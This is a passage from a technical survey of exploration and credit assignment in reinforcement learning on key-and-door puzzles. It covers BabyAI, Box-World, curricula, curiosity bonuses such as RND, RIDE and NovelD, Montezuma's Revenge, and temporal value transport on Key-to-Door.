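| GoToImpUnlock | as GoTo, plus unstated unlocking | 87.2 | 110 |
| BossLevel | all of them | 77 | 84 |

Adding a lock that the instruction points to lowers the network's success only slightly, from 100% on Open to 98.4% on Unlock. An unstated lock lowers success much more, from 99.4% on GoTo to 87.2% on GoToImpUnlock, even though both use the same kind of instruction. GoToImpUnlock's demonstrations are almost twice as long as GoTo's, which may explain part of the drop. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because the network still solved 98.8% of PutNext episodes, where demonstrations average 90 steps.

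Unlike the network, the bot that gives the demonstrations receives each instruction already broken down into its grammatical parts and has ready-made routines for opening, closing, picking up, dropping, going to an object and exploring. It can also take over from any position, so it can correct a learner in the middle of an episode.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also estimated how much experience an agent needs to solve 99% of episodes. They compared agents that imitated the bot with PPO agents rewarded only for completing the instruction. The figures are in thousands.

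| Level | Demonstrations needed | PPO episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

The levels in the first two rows differ almost only in their distractors. In both, the agent has to go to a red ball in a single room. In the first level, every other object is a grey box, while in the second the other objects can be of any kind and colour. This change multiplies the number of PPO episodes needed by about 18 and the number of demonstrations by about five.

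None of these six levels includes a locked door. A million demonstrations were not enough for Unlock by the same 99% standard. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human teacher could realistically replace the bot. It helped somewhat to have the bot demonstrate only episodes that the learner had failed. GoToRedBallGrey then took fewer than 2,000 demonstrations, and the next two levels took about half to two-thirds as many as before.

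### Keys that the agent can waste

A mistake in DoorKey only delays the agent. It can pick up a dropped key again, and unlocking a door does not use up the key. In other puzzles, a wrong choice cannot be undone, so they test whether the agent can tell in advance which choice is right.

The clearest example is Box-World, from *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018). The agent is one pixel in a 12×12-pixel room and sees the whole room. It starts by picking up a loose key and has to reach a white gem locked in a box. Each box contains either the gem or another key, and opens with a key that matches the colour of its lock. Each key works only once, and only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem. The other boxes are on dead-end branches, and opening one of them ends the level.

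The designer sets how many boxes lie on the correct path, how many side branches there are, and how long each branch is. A longer path has more subgoals: a path of n boxes has 2n + 1 if each key, each opened lock and the gem count separately. A path of one box therefore has three, the same number as DoorKey.

Side branches make the task harder because a key may fit two locks, and an agent that only matches colours has to guess between them. If this happens at four points along the path, it gets all four right one time in 16. To choose correctly, it has to follow each branch from colour to colour and see where it ends. Longer branches take longer to rule out, but the agent fails by opening the first wrong box, however long the branch is.

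Box-World is less useful for testing exploration because the reward is not sparse. The agent gets 1 point for each correct box, 10 for the gem and −1 for a wrong box.

Zambaldi and colleagues trained two agents on paths of one to four boxes with up to four side branches. The relational agent used self-attention, which compares every part of the picture with every other part. The baseline agent used convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring parts. The relational agent solved more than 98% of levels and the baseline fewer than 75%. One round of comparisons was enough when side branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more rounds. This fits the idea that each round lets the network follow the path of boxes further.

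They then tested both agents, without further training, on paths longer than any they had seen.

| Test | Relational agent | Baseline agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New pairing of key and lock on the correct path | 97% | 13% |

The baseline's score on familiar levels was a poor predictor of this collapse. In the last test, the agents had seen the pairing during training, but only on side branches.

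Zambaldi and colleagues also built a variant in which each key fits only one lock. An agent can solve it by always opening the lock that matches its key, without looking further ahead. Two Box-World levels with equally long paths can therefore require very different amounts of foresight.

Later work has changed other settings. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows the agent only part of a slightly larger room, so the agent has to remember which keys open which locks. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) still uses Box-World to test relational reasoning, but gives the agent an extra point for picking up the first key.

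DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional environments, has a similar keys-and-doors puzzle. The agent moves through rooms separated by coloured doors and can carry one key at a time. Each key opens one matching door and is then used up, so an agent that opens the wrong door may never reach the goal. The agent sees the rooms only from its own position, so it has to explore and remember the layout before it can work out the right order. Failures are therefore harder to interpret than in Box-World, where the whole puzzle is visible from the start.

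### Does practice on easier versions help?

If an agent never succeeds on a hard task, a designer can also train it on easier ones. Zambaldi and colleagues included one-box levels in training because random play solves 2.3% of those and practically none with four boxes. They mixed levels of different lengths, whereas a curriculum would start with the shortest. According to the Farama Foundation's page on MultiRoom, agents can solve that task if the number of rooms increases gradually.

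Practice on an easier task can reduce or increase the training an agent needs on a harder one. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on one BabyAI level before moving them to another. Practice on GoToLocal, which has one room and many objects, cut the demonstrations needed for GoTo from 341,000–409,000 to 183,000–216,000. Practice on GoToObjMaze, which has the full maze but only one object, raised the number to 444,000–602,000. An agent can solve GoToObjMaze without reading the instruction, so it may have learned to ignore the text and then had to unlearn this.

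The size of the steps in difficulty matters too. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, Schraner's thesis, reports earlier experiments on a football simulator, where plain PPO scored an average return of −1.4 on the hardest setting. Raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule improved the score to −0.48. Raising it in much smaller steps, and only when the agent was already doing well, improved the score to 1. A third curriculum, which used only full matches, scored −2.08, worse than plain PPO. Schraner attributes this to tasks that were too hard at the start.

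Teacher-student methods let a program choose the next task from the student's results. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) introduces one called HAP, in which the teacher earns more when the student does badly. The teacher keeps a score fᵢ for each task i and chooses that task with probability

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

It raises the scores of tasks the student fails and lowers those of tasks the student has mastered. The student first practises each task without the teacher. No task's probability can fall to zero, so that the student doesn't forget what it has learned.

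The experiments include three groups of MiniGrid tasks. The easy group has empty rooms and lava crossings, the middle group has DoorKey and FourRooms, and the hard group has MultiRoom and a task of collecting every object in several rooms. The table gives success rates. TSCL is an older teacher-student method that favours tasks where the student's results are changing fastest, and DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment.

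| Method | Easy | Middle (with DoorKey) | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-ordered curriculum | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| PPO, no curriculum | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| DQN, no curriculum | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| TSCL | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| HAP | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Trained people | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

HAP roughly doubled PPO's success rate on the middle group of tasks but still failed more than half the time. Neither TSCL nor the hand-ordered curriculum beat plain PPO on those tasks. The hand-ordered curriculum did worst on the easy tasks, perhaps because the agent forgot them after moving on, but it matched HAP on the hard ones.

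The paper reports that HAP reaches 71% of human performance on challenging MiniGrid tasks. That figure matches the averages over all three groups (0.527 for HAP and 0.747 for people). On the hard group alone, HAP reaches 43%. The human scores are oddly low for such simple puzzles, which suggests that the step limits or the controls made the tasks harder than usual. The middle group combines two tasks, so its score does not measure HAP's performance on DoorKey alone.

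### Levels at the edge of the agent's ability

HAP's teacher chooses from a short list of tasks, while other methods choose among thousands of generated layouts or build new ones. Prioritized Level Replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced, replays the layouts from which the agent seems to have most left to learn. It usually estimates this from the gap between the value function's predictions and the actual returns. In tests on mixtures of ObstructedMaze levels, it moved from easier to harder levels without information about their difficulty.

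This measure has a weakness in tasks with sparse rewards. Predictions and returns both stay at about zero until the first success, so an unsolved layout scores as if the agent could learn nothing from it. The method would have no basis for choosing among 16×16 DoorKey grids that the agent never solves. It needs some layouts easy enough for the agent to solve occasionally.

If a program that builds levels earned a reward whenever the agent failed, as HAP's teacher does, it could simply build levels with no solution. PAIRED, by Michael Dennis and colleagues, avoids this by training two agents and rewarding the builder for the difference between their returns. An impossible level earns the builder nothing, because both agents fail. ACCEL, a later method by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, starts with simple levels, makes small random changes and keeps the changed levels that seem most useful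 for learning. Gradual changes should suit door-and-key tasks, since a lock could be added to a level that the agent can already solve. But the main grid experiments with both methods used mazes without keys, so they do not show how well this works.

XLand-MiniGrid, which Alexander Nikulin and colleagues released in 2024, varies the rules as well as the layout. Each task combines a goal, some starting objects and rules about what happens when certain objects meet, such as two of them turning into a third. The agent has to discover the rules by trial and error. Designers can lengthen the chain of steps to the goal and add rules that waste a needed object, much like the wrong boxes in Box-World. The library includes millions of ready-made tasks and runs fast enough on graphics processors for agents to train on large numbers of them.

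Having this many different tasks to train on doesn't by itself produce a general agent. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained a single DQN-type agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once, and its success rate fell as they added tasks. Rewards for subgoals helped, but the agent still struggled because it wasn't told which subgoal it was working on. Only an agent that received both the subgoal rewards and a description of its current subgoal kept a high success rate on all ten tasks.

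## Does curiosity lead the agent to the key?

Until its first success, a PPO or DQN agent has almost nothing to learn from. One remedy is to let the agent give itself a bonus for reaching something new. This bonus is an *intrinsic reward*, because the agent computes it for itself, while the reward from the environment is *extrinsic*. The agent learns from the sum

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

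where the designer chooses the weight β. The bonus contains no information about keys or doors. The hope is that the agent will pick up the key because holding it is new, and open the door because the room behind it is new.

### A count bonus and the first key

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s during training:

intrinsic reward = 1 / √N(s)

The first visit to a state gives a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Kayal and colleagues multiply this bonus by a β of 0.005, so a first visit adds 0.005 to the total reward, while reaching the goal adds up to 1.

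Suppose the 6×6 layout from the first section stays the same, the agent counts full states, and it has visited each of the 28 states without the key 100 times. Every step among these states then gives the same reward of 0.1.

The agent then picks up the key by chance. Its square and direction are unchanged, but it has never been there with the key, so the count for this state is 1 and the bonus is 1. Although the agent has crossed this room many times, all 32 combinations of square and direction are new states when it holds the key, so the next step also earns 1. The seven steps from picking up the key to opening the door earn 7 in total, compared with 0.7 for seven steps without the key. The agent therefore has a reason to pick up the key again long before it has seen the goal. As it repeats this, the bonus in the first room fades, and the states behind the door then give the largest bonuses.

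Dropping the key also leads to new states. The key can lie on seven squares other than its original one, and each gives 28 more states, or 196 in all. A count bonus rewards these as much as the 32 states in which the agent holds the key, so a curious agent may spend a long time moving the key around.

Kayal and colleagues' agent counts observations rather than full states. Carrying the key has a similar effect, because MiniGrid shows a carried object on the agent's own square, which changes every view. On a fixed 16×16 layout, their count-based agent returned to the area around the key more often.

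### Novelty in images

Counting works badly with images, because two pictures of the same situation can differ in a few pixels and so count as different states. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their agent trains a model that assigns each image a probability, based on the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that image once more. If the model behaved like a real count, with N̂ sightings among n̂ images, then

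ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing the image once more raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 2, and the image is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, N̂ is about 196. The bonus is roughly 1/√N̂.

Random network distillation, or RND, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no probabilities. It uses two networks. The target network Z has random weights that never change, and the predictor ẑ learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation o that the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's error:

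intrinsic reward = ‖Z(o) − ẑ(o)‖

The error is small for observations that resemble those in the training data and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards surprise. One network, φ, reduces each observation to a list of numbers, called features. Another, f, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action a:

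intrinsic reward = ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

ICM trains the features φ so that a third network can predict from them which action the agent took. This makes φ less likely to encode details that have nothing to do with the agent.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of these ideas was Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. The first key is visible from the start. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and across to a platform, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder. The player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. Collecting the key earns 100 points, the first reward in the game, and the player must then get back up to a locked door.

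DeepMind's DQN, presented in *Nature* in 2015, matched or beat a professional games tester on many Atari games but scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Later methods scored much higher on that game.

| Year | Method | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | DQN | 0 |
| 2015 | Professional games tester | 4,367 |
| 2016 | DQN with pseudo-counts | over 3,000 |
| 2018 | PPO with RND | about 8,000 |
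| 2019 | Go-Explore | over 43,000 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | over 650,000 |

With pseudo-counts, the agent visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. RND was the first of these methods to beat the human average without demonstrations. Curiosity accounted for only part of its score, because plain PPO with the same very long training reached about 2,500.

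Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber designed Go-Explore to fix a problem they called *detachment*. An agent may use up the bonus at the start of one corridor, follow a bonus elsewhere, and then have no reason to return to the unexplored part of the first corridor. Go-Explore shrinks each frame to a tiny grey picture, treats frames with the same picture as one place, and saves the game state at each place. It then repeatedly restores a saved state, acts at random from there, and saves any new places it finds. Afterwards, it trains a network to reproduce the best route reliably.

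The version with knowledge of the game defines a place by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys the player holds. Picking up a key therefore makes every position a new place, as in the DoorKey example. This version's best run scored nearly 18 million, above the human record.

These results relied on restoring saved states, which a game emulator allows but most real environments don't. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues published a version that can return to a place by following a trained policy instead. The game has not been an open challenge since then, and in 2025 and 2026 it is mainly a benchmark for new exploration methods. Some recent work on curiosity doesn't use it. Kayal and colleagues leave Atari games to future work, and Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) test only on MiniGrid in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*.

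### Why counts should start again in each episode

The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge are the same in every game, so the agent's visit counts from earlier episodes still apply. DoorKey and KeyCorridor generate a new layout for each episode. If the agent counts visits to full states in these tasks, almost every state is new, so the bonus is about the same at every step and doesn't guide the agent.

In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) trained agents for 50 million steps on a ten-room version of MultiRoom, with an exploration bonus as the only reward, and recorded the farthest room each agent reached within 200 steps.

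| Bonus | Same layout every time | New layout every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICM | room 6 | room 2 |
| RND | room 9 | room 3 |
| Count | room 9 | room 4 |
| RIDE | room 10 | room 10 |

*Rank the Episodes* gives a simple example of how a curiosity bonus can keep an agent from its goal. The agent has to walk to the end of a corridor, and the third square has one of ten appearances, chosen at random in each episode. That square keeps looking fairly new, so the bonus draws the agent to it, and the agent may never go further.

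Part of the solution is to compute the bonus from the agent's partial view, since similar views recur in different layouts. In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) found that RND averaged a return of 0.89 on KeyCorridor S3R3 with partial views, and 0 when both the bonus and the policy used the whole grid.

The other part is to keep a second count that resets to zero at the start of each episode. It records only where the agent has been in the current episode, so it means the same thing in every layout. Under this count, the room also counts as new again each time the agent picks up the key, even after thousands of episodes.

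RAPID, the method in *Rank the Episodes*, scores whole episodes and trains the agent to imitate its highest-scoring ones. The score combines the share of visited states that are distinct within the episode, the average lifelong count bonus and the extrinsic reward. On the twelve-room MultiRoom, the return was 0.64 with the full score, 0.63 without the count bonus and 0.001 without the distinct-state share. Both terms mattered on KeyCorridor S4R3, where the return was 0.47 with the full score, 0.24 without the count bonus and 0.15 without the distinct-state share.

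Lifelong counts can still help when layouts have a lot in common. Kayal and colleagues cite a study by Mikael Henaff and colleagues, which found that lifelong bonuses tend to work well in MiniHack tasks of this kind, while per-episode bonuses tend to work well in tasks with little shared structure.

### RIDE, AMIGo and NovelD

RIDE rewards the agent for changing its surroundings. It uses the same kind of features φ as ICM, but it measures how far they move in one step instead of how surprising the move is:

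intrinsic reward = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N_ep(sₜ₊₁)

N_ep is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. Dividing by its square root reduces the reward for going back and forth between states, for example by opening and closing the same door. In a seven-room MultiRoom, RIDE's average reward was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. RND gave about 0.003 for each. RIDE therefore favours the kinds of action that a locked-door puzzle needs, although nobody specified which objects matter.

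AMIGo, the method of Campero and colleagues, rewards the agent for meeting goals rather than for novelty. A teacher network picks a square on the grid, and the agent, or student, has to change what is on it by walking onto the square, picking up a key there or opening a door. The faster the student succeeds, the larger its reward. The teacher gets a reward of 0.7 if the student succeeds in at least t* steps, and a penalty of 0.3 if the student is quicker or never succeeds. After ten successes in a row that each took more than t* steps, t* goes up by one. The teacher's reward therefore favors goals that are hard but achievable. The teacher typically starts with nearby squares, moves on to squares behind doors, and finally chooses goals that require moving objects.

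The teacher also gets a bonus for choosing squares whose contents differ between one episode and the next. This is a strong hint, because keys and doors move between layouts while the outer walls do not. Without the bonus, AMIGo needed 400 million steps on KeyCorridor S3R3 instead of 7 million, and it failed on the four hardest tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, proposed a bonus for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states. They later renamed the method NovelD. Its formula is

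intrinsic reward = max(1/N(sₜ₊₁) − 1/N(sₜ), 0), on the first visit in the episode

and zero on later visits in the same episode. N is the lifelong count, which they estimate with RND.

In the DoorKey example, picking up the key for the first time takes the agent from a state with 100 visits to one with a single visit, so the bonus is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The next step is from one new state to another, so its bonus is 1 − 1 = 0. The count bonus would have given 1 for that step and for every other new step around the room, whereas NovelD concentrates the reward on the moment the agent gets the key. Once the agent has often carried the key around the room, opening the door for the first time earns a bonus of 0.99. Dropping the key on a new square also earns a bonus.

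In the published paper, *NovelD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that RND tends to explore one new area for a long time and neglect the others. A bonus given at the boundary of the explored region depends less on how much unexplored space lies beyond the boundary, so the agent explores more evenly. They also report that NovelD outperforms RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze

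The table compares average returns in two sets of experiments. Campero and colleagues trained agents for up to 500 million steps on the harder tasks, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 120 million. A return of about 0.9 means the agent nearly always succeeds. A dash means the task was not part of the experiment.

| Task | RND (Campero) | RIDE (Campero) | AMIGo (Campero) | RND (Zhang) | RIDE (Zhang) | NovelD (Zhang) |
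| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KeyCorridor S3R3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| KeyCorridor S4R3 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| KeyCorridor S5R3 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| KeyCorridor S6R3 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | solved |
| ObstructedMaze 2Dlh | – | – | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | solved |
| ObstructedMaze 2Dlhb | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | solved |
| ObstructedMaze 1Q | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | solved |
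| ObstructedMaze Full | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | solved |

AMIGo needed 7 million steps for KeyCorridor S3R3, 140 million for S4R3 and 300 million for S5R3. Its averages on the two larger sizes combine runs that solved the task with runs that failed. On ObstructedMaze 1Q, only one run in five succeeded, after about 370 million steps. NovelD solved the larger KeyCorridor tasks within 40 million steps and was the only method to solve the full ObstructedMaze.

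The two sets of results don't agree well. RIDE scored 0.19 on KeyCorridor S4R3 in one and 0.93 in the other, although the lower score came from longer training. Both papers also report results for IMPALA, a standard algorithm with no bonus. On KeyCorridor S3R3, Campero and colleagues list its return as 0, a figure they took from Raileanu and Rocktäschel's experiments, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.91. If IMPALA can solve this task without a bonus, solving it is weak evidence that any bonus helps.

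Training time explains some of the other differences. RND and RIDE both failed on ObstructedMaze 2Dlhb within 120 million steps but did well when trained for up to 500 million, so NovelD's advantage on that task is that it learns faster.

### Do the counts give the answer away?

Ramesh and colleagues object that NovelD and similar methods take their per-episode counts from the simulator. The formula in the BeBold paper counts observations, but Ramesh and colleagues say that in MiniGrid these methods count true states. An agent with a partial view can't always tell whether it has been somewhere before, because two empty corners look the same, but the simulator's count distinguishes them. Ramesh and colleagues found that these counts can be enough to explore MiniGrid without any other bonus.

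They compared four exploration methods, NovelD, RND, AGAC and their own, and first ran all of them without these counts. With the counts, NovelD and AGAC solved the three tasks that none of the four had solved without them: KeyCorridor S5R3, the twelve-room MultiRoom and ObstructedMaze 2Dlhb.

One reply is that the counts are used only to compute the bonus during training, so the finished policy doesn't need them. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve a simulated task, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn without a simulator. A better reply for that case is that Ramesh and colleagues' own method, given views in all four directions, solved two of these three tasks without the counts.

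### Can noise distract a curious agent?

An agent that is rewarded for surprise may stop in front of anything unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random pictures. Raileanu and Rocktäschel built a version of it in MultiRoom, with a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. ICM's performance dropped because the agent was drawn to the ball, and the count-based agent took longer to learn. RIDE was less affected because its features are unlikely to record changes that the agent can't control.

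Ramesh and colleagues deal with noise differently. They train several predictors and set the bonus to the predictors' average error multiplied by how much the predictors disagree. If an outcome is random, the error never disappears, but the predictors eventually settle on the same average, so the bonus goes to zero. The researchers tested this on a combination lock with 100 stages, ten actions per stage and noisy observations. After 20 million steps, their agent reached the end in all ten runs, while RND got to stage 46 on average. Their predictors also look several steps ahead, which may also explain some of the difference.

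Standard DoorKey has no noisy television, because its rules are deterministic once the layout is fixed. But its random layouts cause a milder form of the same problem, as in the corridor example.

### How much does curiosity help on DoorKey?

Kayal and colleagues compared several bonuses on DoorKey, using PPO as the base algorithm and running each bonus five times. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, each agent took to reach the goal for the first and third time. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for choosing its actions less predictably.

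| Bonus | 16×16 grid, encoded view: first | third | 8×8 grid, images: first | third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,242 | 3,187 | 31 | 76 |
| Count | 496 | 783 | 93 | 144 |
| Entropy | 595 | 3,301 | 27 | 125 |
| ICM | 1,089 | 1,684 | 445 | 714 |

On the 16×16 grid, plain PPO reached the goal after 1.2 million steps, or about 485 full-length episodes. This confirms that the effective horizon's prediction of 10^15 steps is far too high for the standard version.

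The count bonus cut the time to the first success by a factor of 2.5, but the five runs varied too much to establish this firmly. The bonus made a bigger difference after the first success. Plain PPO took another 1.9 million steps to reach its third success, while the count-based agent took only 290,000. The count-based agent also had the highest return by the end of training, followed by ICM, while plain PPO struggled to solve the task.

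With images, curiosity slowed the agent down. The agent with the count bonus took three times as long as plain PPO to reach the goal for the first time, and the agent with ICM took 14 times as long. For the count bonus, Kayal and colleagues used SimHash, which converts each image into a 16-bit code and counts how often each code occurs. They think SimHash misses important details, such as the key. They also kept the settings from the experiments with encoded views, so better tuning might reduce the delay.

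Other careful comparisons also found smaller or less reliable gains than the papers that introduced the methods. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) ran each agent ten times. Their base algorithm was A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, and their curious agent earned a bonus for observations that a network found hard to compress. On the 8×8 DoorKey, the curious agent needed 1.2 million steps on average, compared with 2.8 million for plain A2C, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). It became significant only when they left out one run, in which plain A2C had failed. There was no significant difference on the smallest KeyCorridor, but on a three-room MultiRoom the curious agent was about 20 times as fast.

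Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues found a similar pattern in Atari games. They added several exploration bonuses to the same base agent and compared them with occasional random actions. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain across the other games that are hard to explore, so good results on that one game had made the methods look more general than they were.

### Choosing the weight

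All these results depend on the bonus weight, β. If it is too small, the agent explores little more than it would without a bonus. If it is too large, the agent may keep seeking novelty instead of reaching the goal, particularly with RIDE, whose bonus doesn't fade to zero. The best weight also differs between bonuses. Kayal and colleagues use 0.005 for counts and 0.05 for ICM.

Nguyen and Nguyen let the agent learn the weight. Their method, ACWI, adds a small network that gives each state its own weight β(s), between 0.1 and 2, and multiplies the result by 0.001. They train this network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the extrinsic return that follows. The weight should therefore go up near the key if surprising moves there tend to come before successes, and go down in a far corner if surprises there don't.

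One study compared ACWI with ICM at five fixed weights. On the 8×8 DoorKey and KeyCorridor S3R3, ACWI learned faster early in training and varied less between runs. A well-chosen fixed weight could be competitive on a single task, but no fixed weight did well on all of them. On DoorKey, the learned weights fell towards the minimum late in training, when the agent no longer needed to explore.

ACWI had no clear advantage in a 16×16 empty room. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the extreme rarity of rewards there, but that is doubtful, because Kayal and colleagues' plain PPO agent first reached the goal in a room of that size after only about 15,000 steps. A simpler explanation is that the agent gains little from choosing where to be curious when the room is empty.

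The paper's more general point about rare rewards still holds. Before the first success, every extrinsic return is zero, so there is no correlation to learn from, and ACWI behaves like a fixed weight. It can help only once the agent has some successes and can start to connect them with what it did earlier.

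## How does the agent learn that the key mattered?

An agent that has reached the goal once still has to learn which of its earlier actions led to the reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Its first success may take hundreds of steps, most of them wasted, and the reward at the end doesn't indicate which steps helped.

An agent can succeed and still fail to learn from it. On the 16×16 DoorKey, Kayal and colleagues' plain PPO agent needed more steps to get from its first success to its third than to reach the first, so it can't have learned much from that first success.

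*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) largely removed exploration from the problem by putting one perfect episode in each agent's memory before training. In its task, the agent moves along a chain of positions by choosing the correct action at each one, and earns a reward of 1 only at the end. The other action ends the episode immediately for just under half that reward. Every existing method in the comparison, including PPO, had collapsed once the chain reached 15 positions. The task is harsher than DoorKey, which has no smaller reward for ending early, but it shows that one success may not be enough for an agent to learn from.

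### How value travels back from the goal

The simplest learner keeps a table with one value per state. After each step, it moves the value of the state it has just left towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If it starts with every value at zero and repeats the fifteen moves of the 6×6 example from the first section, the first success gives a value only to the state just before the goal. Each later success carries some of that value back one more step, so it reaches the decision to pick up the key, at step 4, on the twelfth success. Li and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes grows in proportion to the length of the task.

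PPO and DQN are faster. DQN stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, so values can spread back without new successes. PPO usually passes credit back over many steps at once. If the value function still predicts zero everywhere, an action k steps before the reward gets credit of

(γλ)^k × reward

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and λ at a typical 0.95, picking up the key 11 steps before the goal earns about half of the reward in the first update. If the agent wanders for 300 steps between the key and the goal, the fraction is about one in 100 million. A slow first success therefore teaches PPO about the last few moves and almost nothing about the key.

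Once the values have spread, the discount factor limits how much a later reward can add to the value of an early action. The table gives the share of a reward that remains after different delays.

| Discount factor γ | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 44% | 1.7% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.998 | 96% | 82% | 37% |

Delay is a small problem in DoorKey for an agent that already knows the way. Even the 16×16 layout in BRIDGE takes only 29 moves, so discounting leaves about three quarters of the final reward at the first move. In a task where picking up the key leads to a reward 500 steps later, the same discount factor leaves less than 1%.

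Raising the discount factor γ towards 1 would help, but the agent would then judge each action by all later rewards, including those the action did not affect.

### Key-to-Door: a long wait and unrelated rewards

*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task called Key-to-Door to study this problem. The environment moves the agent through three phases. In the first, the agent can pick up a key, which gives no reward. In the second, it collects apples for points. In the third, it can open a door and reach a reward only if it picked up the key. The agent can easily pick up the key by chance, so the main difficulty is connecting the key with a reward that comes much later.

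The apples make this difficult because they add noise. Two episodes may have different returns because of the key or because of the apples, and the return is only one number. Hung and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. Let Δθ be the change that one batch of experience makes to the network's behaviour in the first phase. Without discounting, the ratio is approximately

‖average Δθ‖² / (C × variance of apple rewards + variance of Δθ without apples)

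where C doesn't depend on the rewards. When the apples dominate the noise, doubling their variance roughly halves the ratio, and the agent needs about twice as much experience to make up for it.

A related task separates the effects of delay and noise. The agent has to look for a coloured square, then spends 30 seconds (450 steps) collecting apples, and finally has to choose the matching colour. When apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square. They learned more slowly when each apple was worth one point, and at five points per apple none of the standard agents learned to do it. Since the delay was the same each time, the difference came from the noise added by the apple rewards.

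Key-to-Door gave similar results. Even a simple agent without discounting (γ = 1) learned to pick up the key when the apple rewards varied little, but it did worse as they varied more.

*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a small grid version of the task with 15 steps for the key, 90 for the apples and 15 for the door, which gives a reward of 10. Each apple gives either nothing or a large reward, and the designer can change the variance without changing the average. For example, an apple with a mean of 1 and a variance of 25 gives 26 points one time in 26. The combined reward from ten such apples has a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is more than the door's reward. With γ at 0.99 and 105 steps between key and door, the door's reward is discounted to about a third of its value at the key. Noise can therefore be a bigger obstacle than discounting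 in this version.

### Using memory to skip the wait

Hung and colleagues' solution, *temporal value transport*, uses the agent's memory to connect taking the key with reaching the door. The agent stores a compressed description of every step and can search these descriptions later. At the door, it has to predict how much reward is coming, which depends on whether it took the key. Learning to predict this also teaches it to recall taking the key.

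The algorithm treats a strong recall as evidence that the earlier moment mattered. If the agent at time t₃ recalls time t₁, the return that it uses to judge its action at t₁ becomes

r(t₁) + γV(t₁ + 1) + αV(t₃)

where V is the value function. The first two terms are the usual ones. The third transfers value directly from the door to the key, and α discounts it once, however long the wait was. If the value at the door is 10 and α is 0.9, the agent gets a bonus of 9 for taking the key. Ordinary discounting at 0.99 over 450 steps would leave 0.11. The algorithm ignores weak recalls and recalls of very recent events, which ordinary learning already covers.

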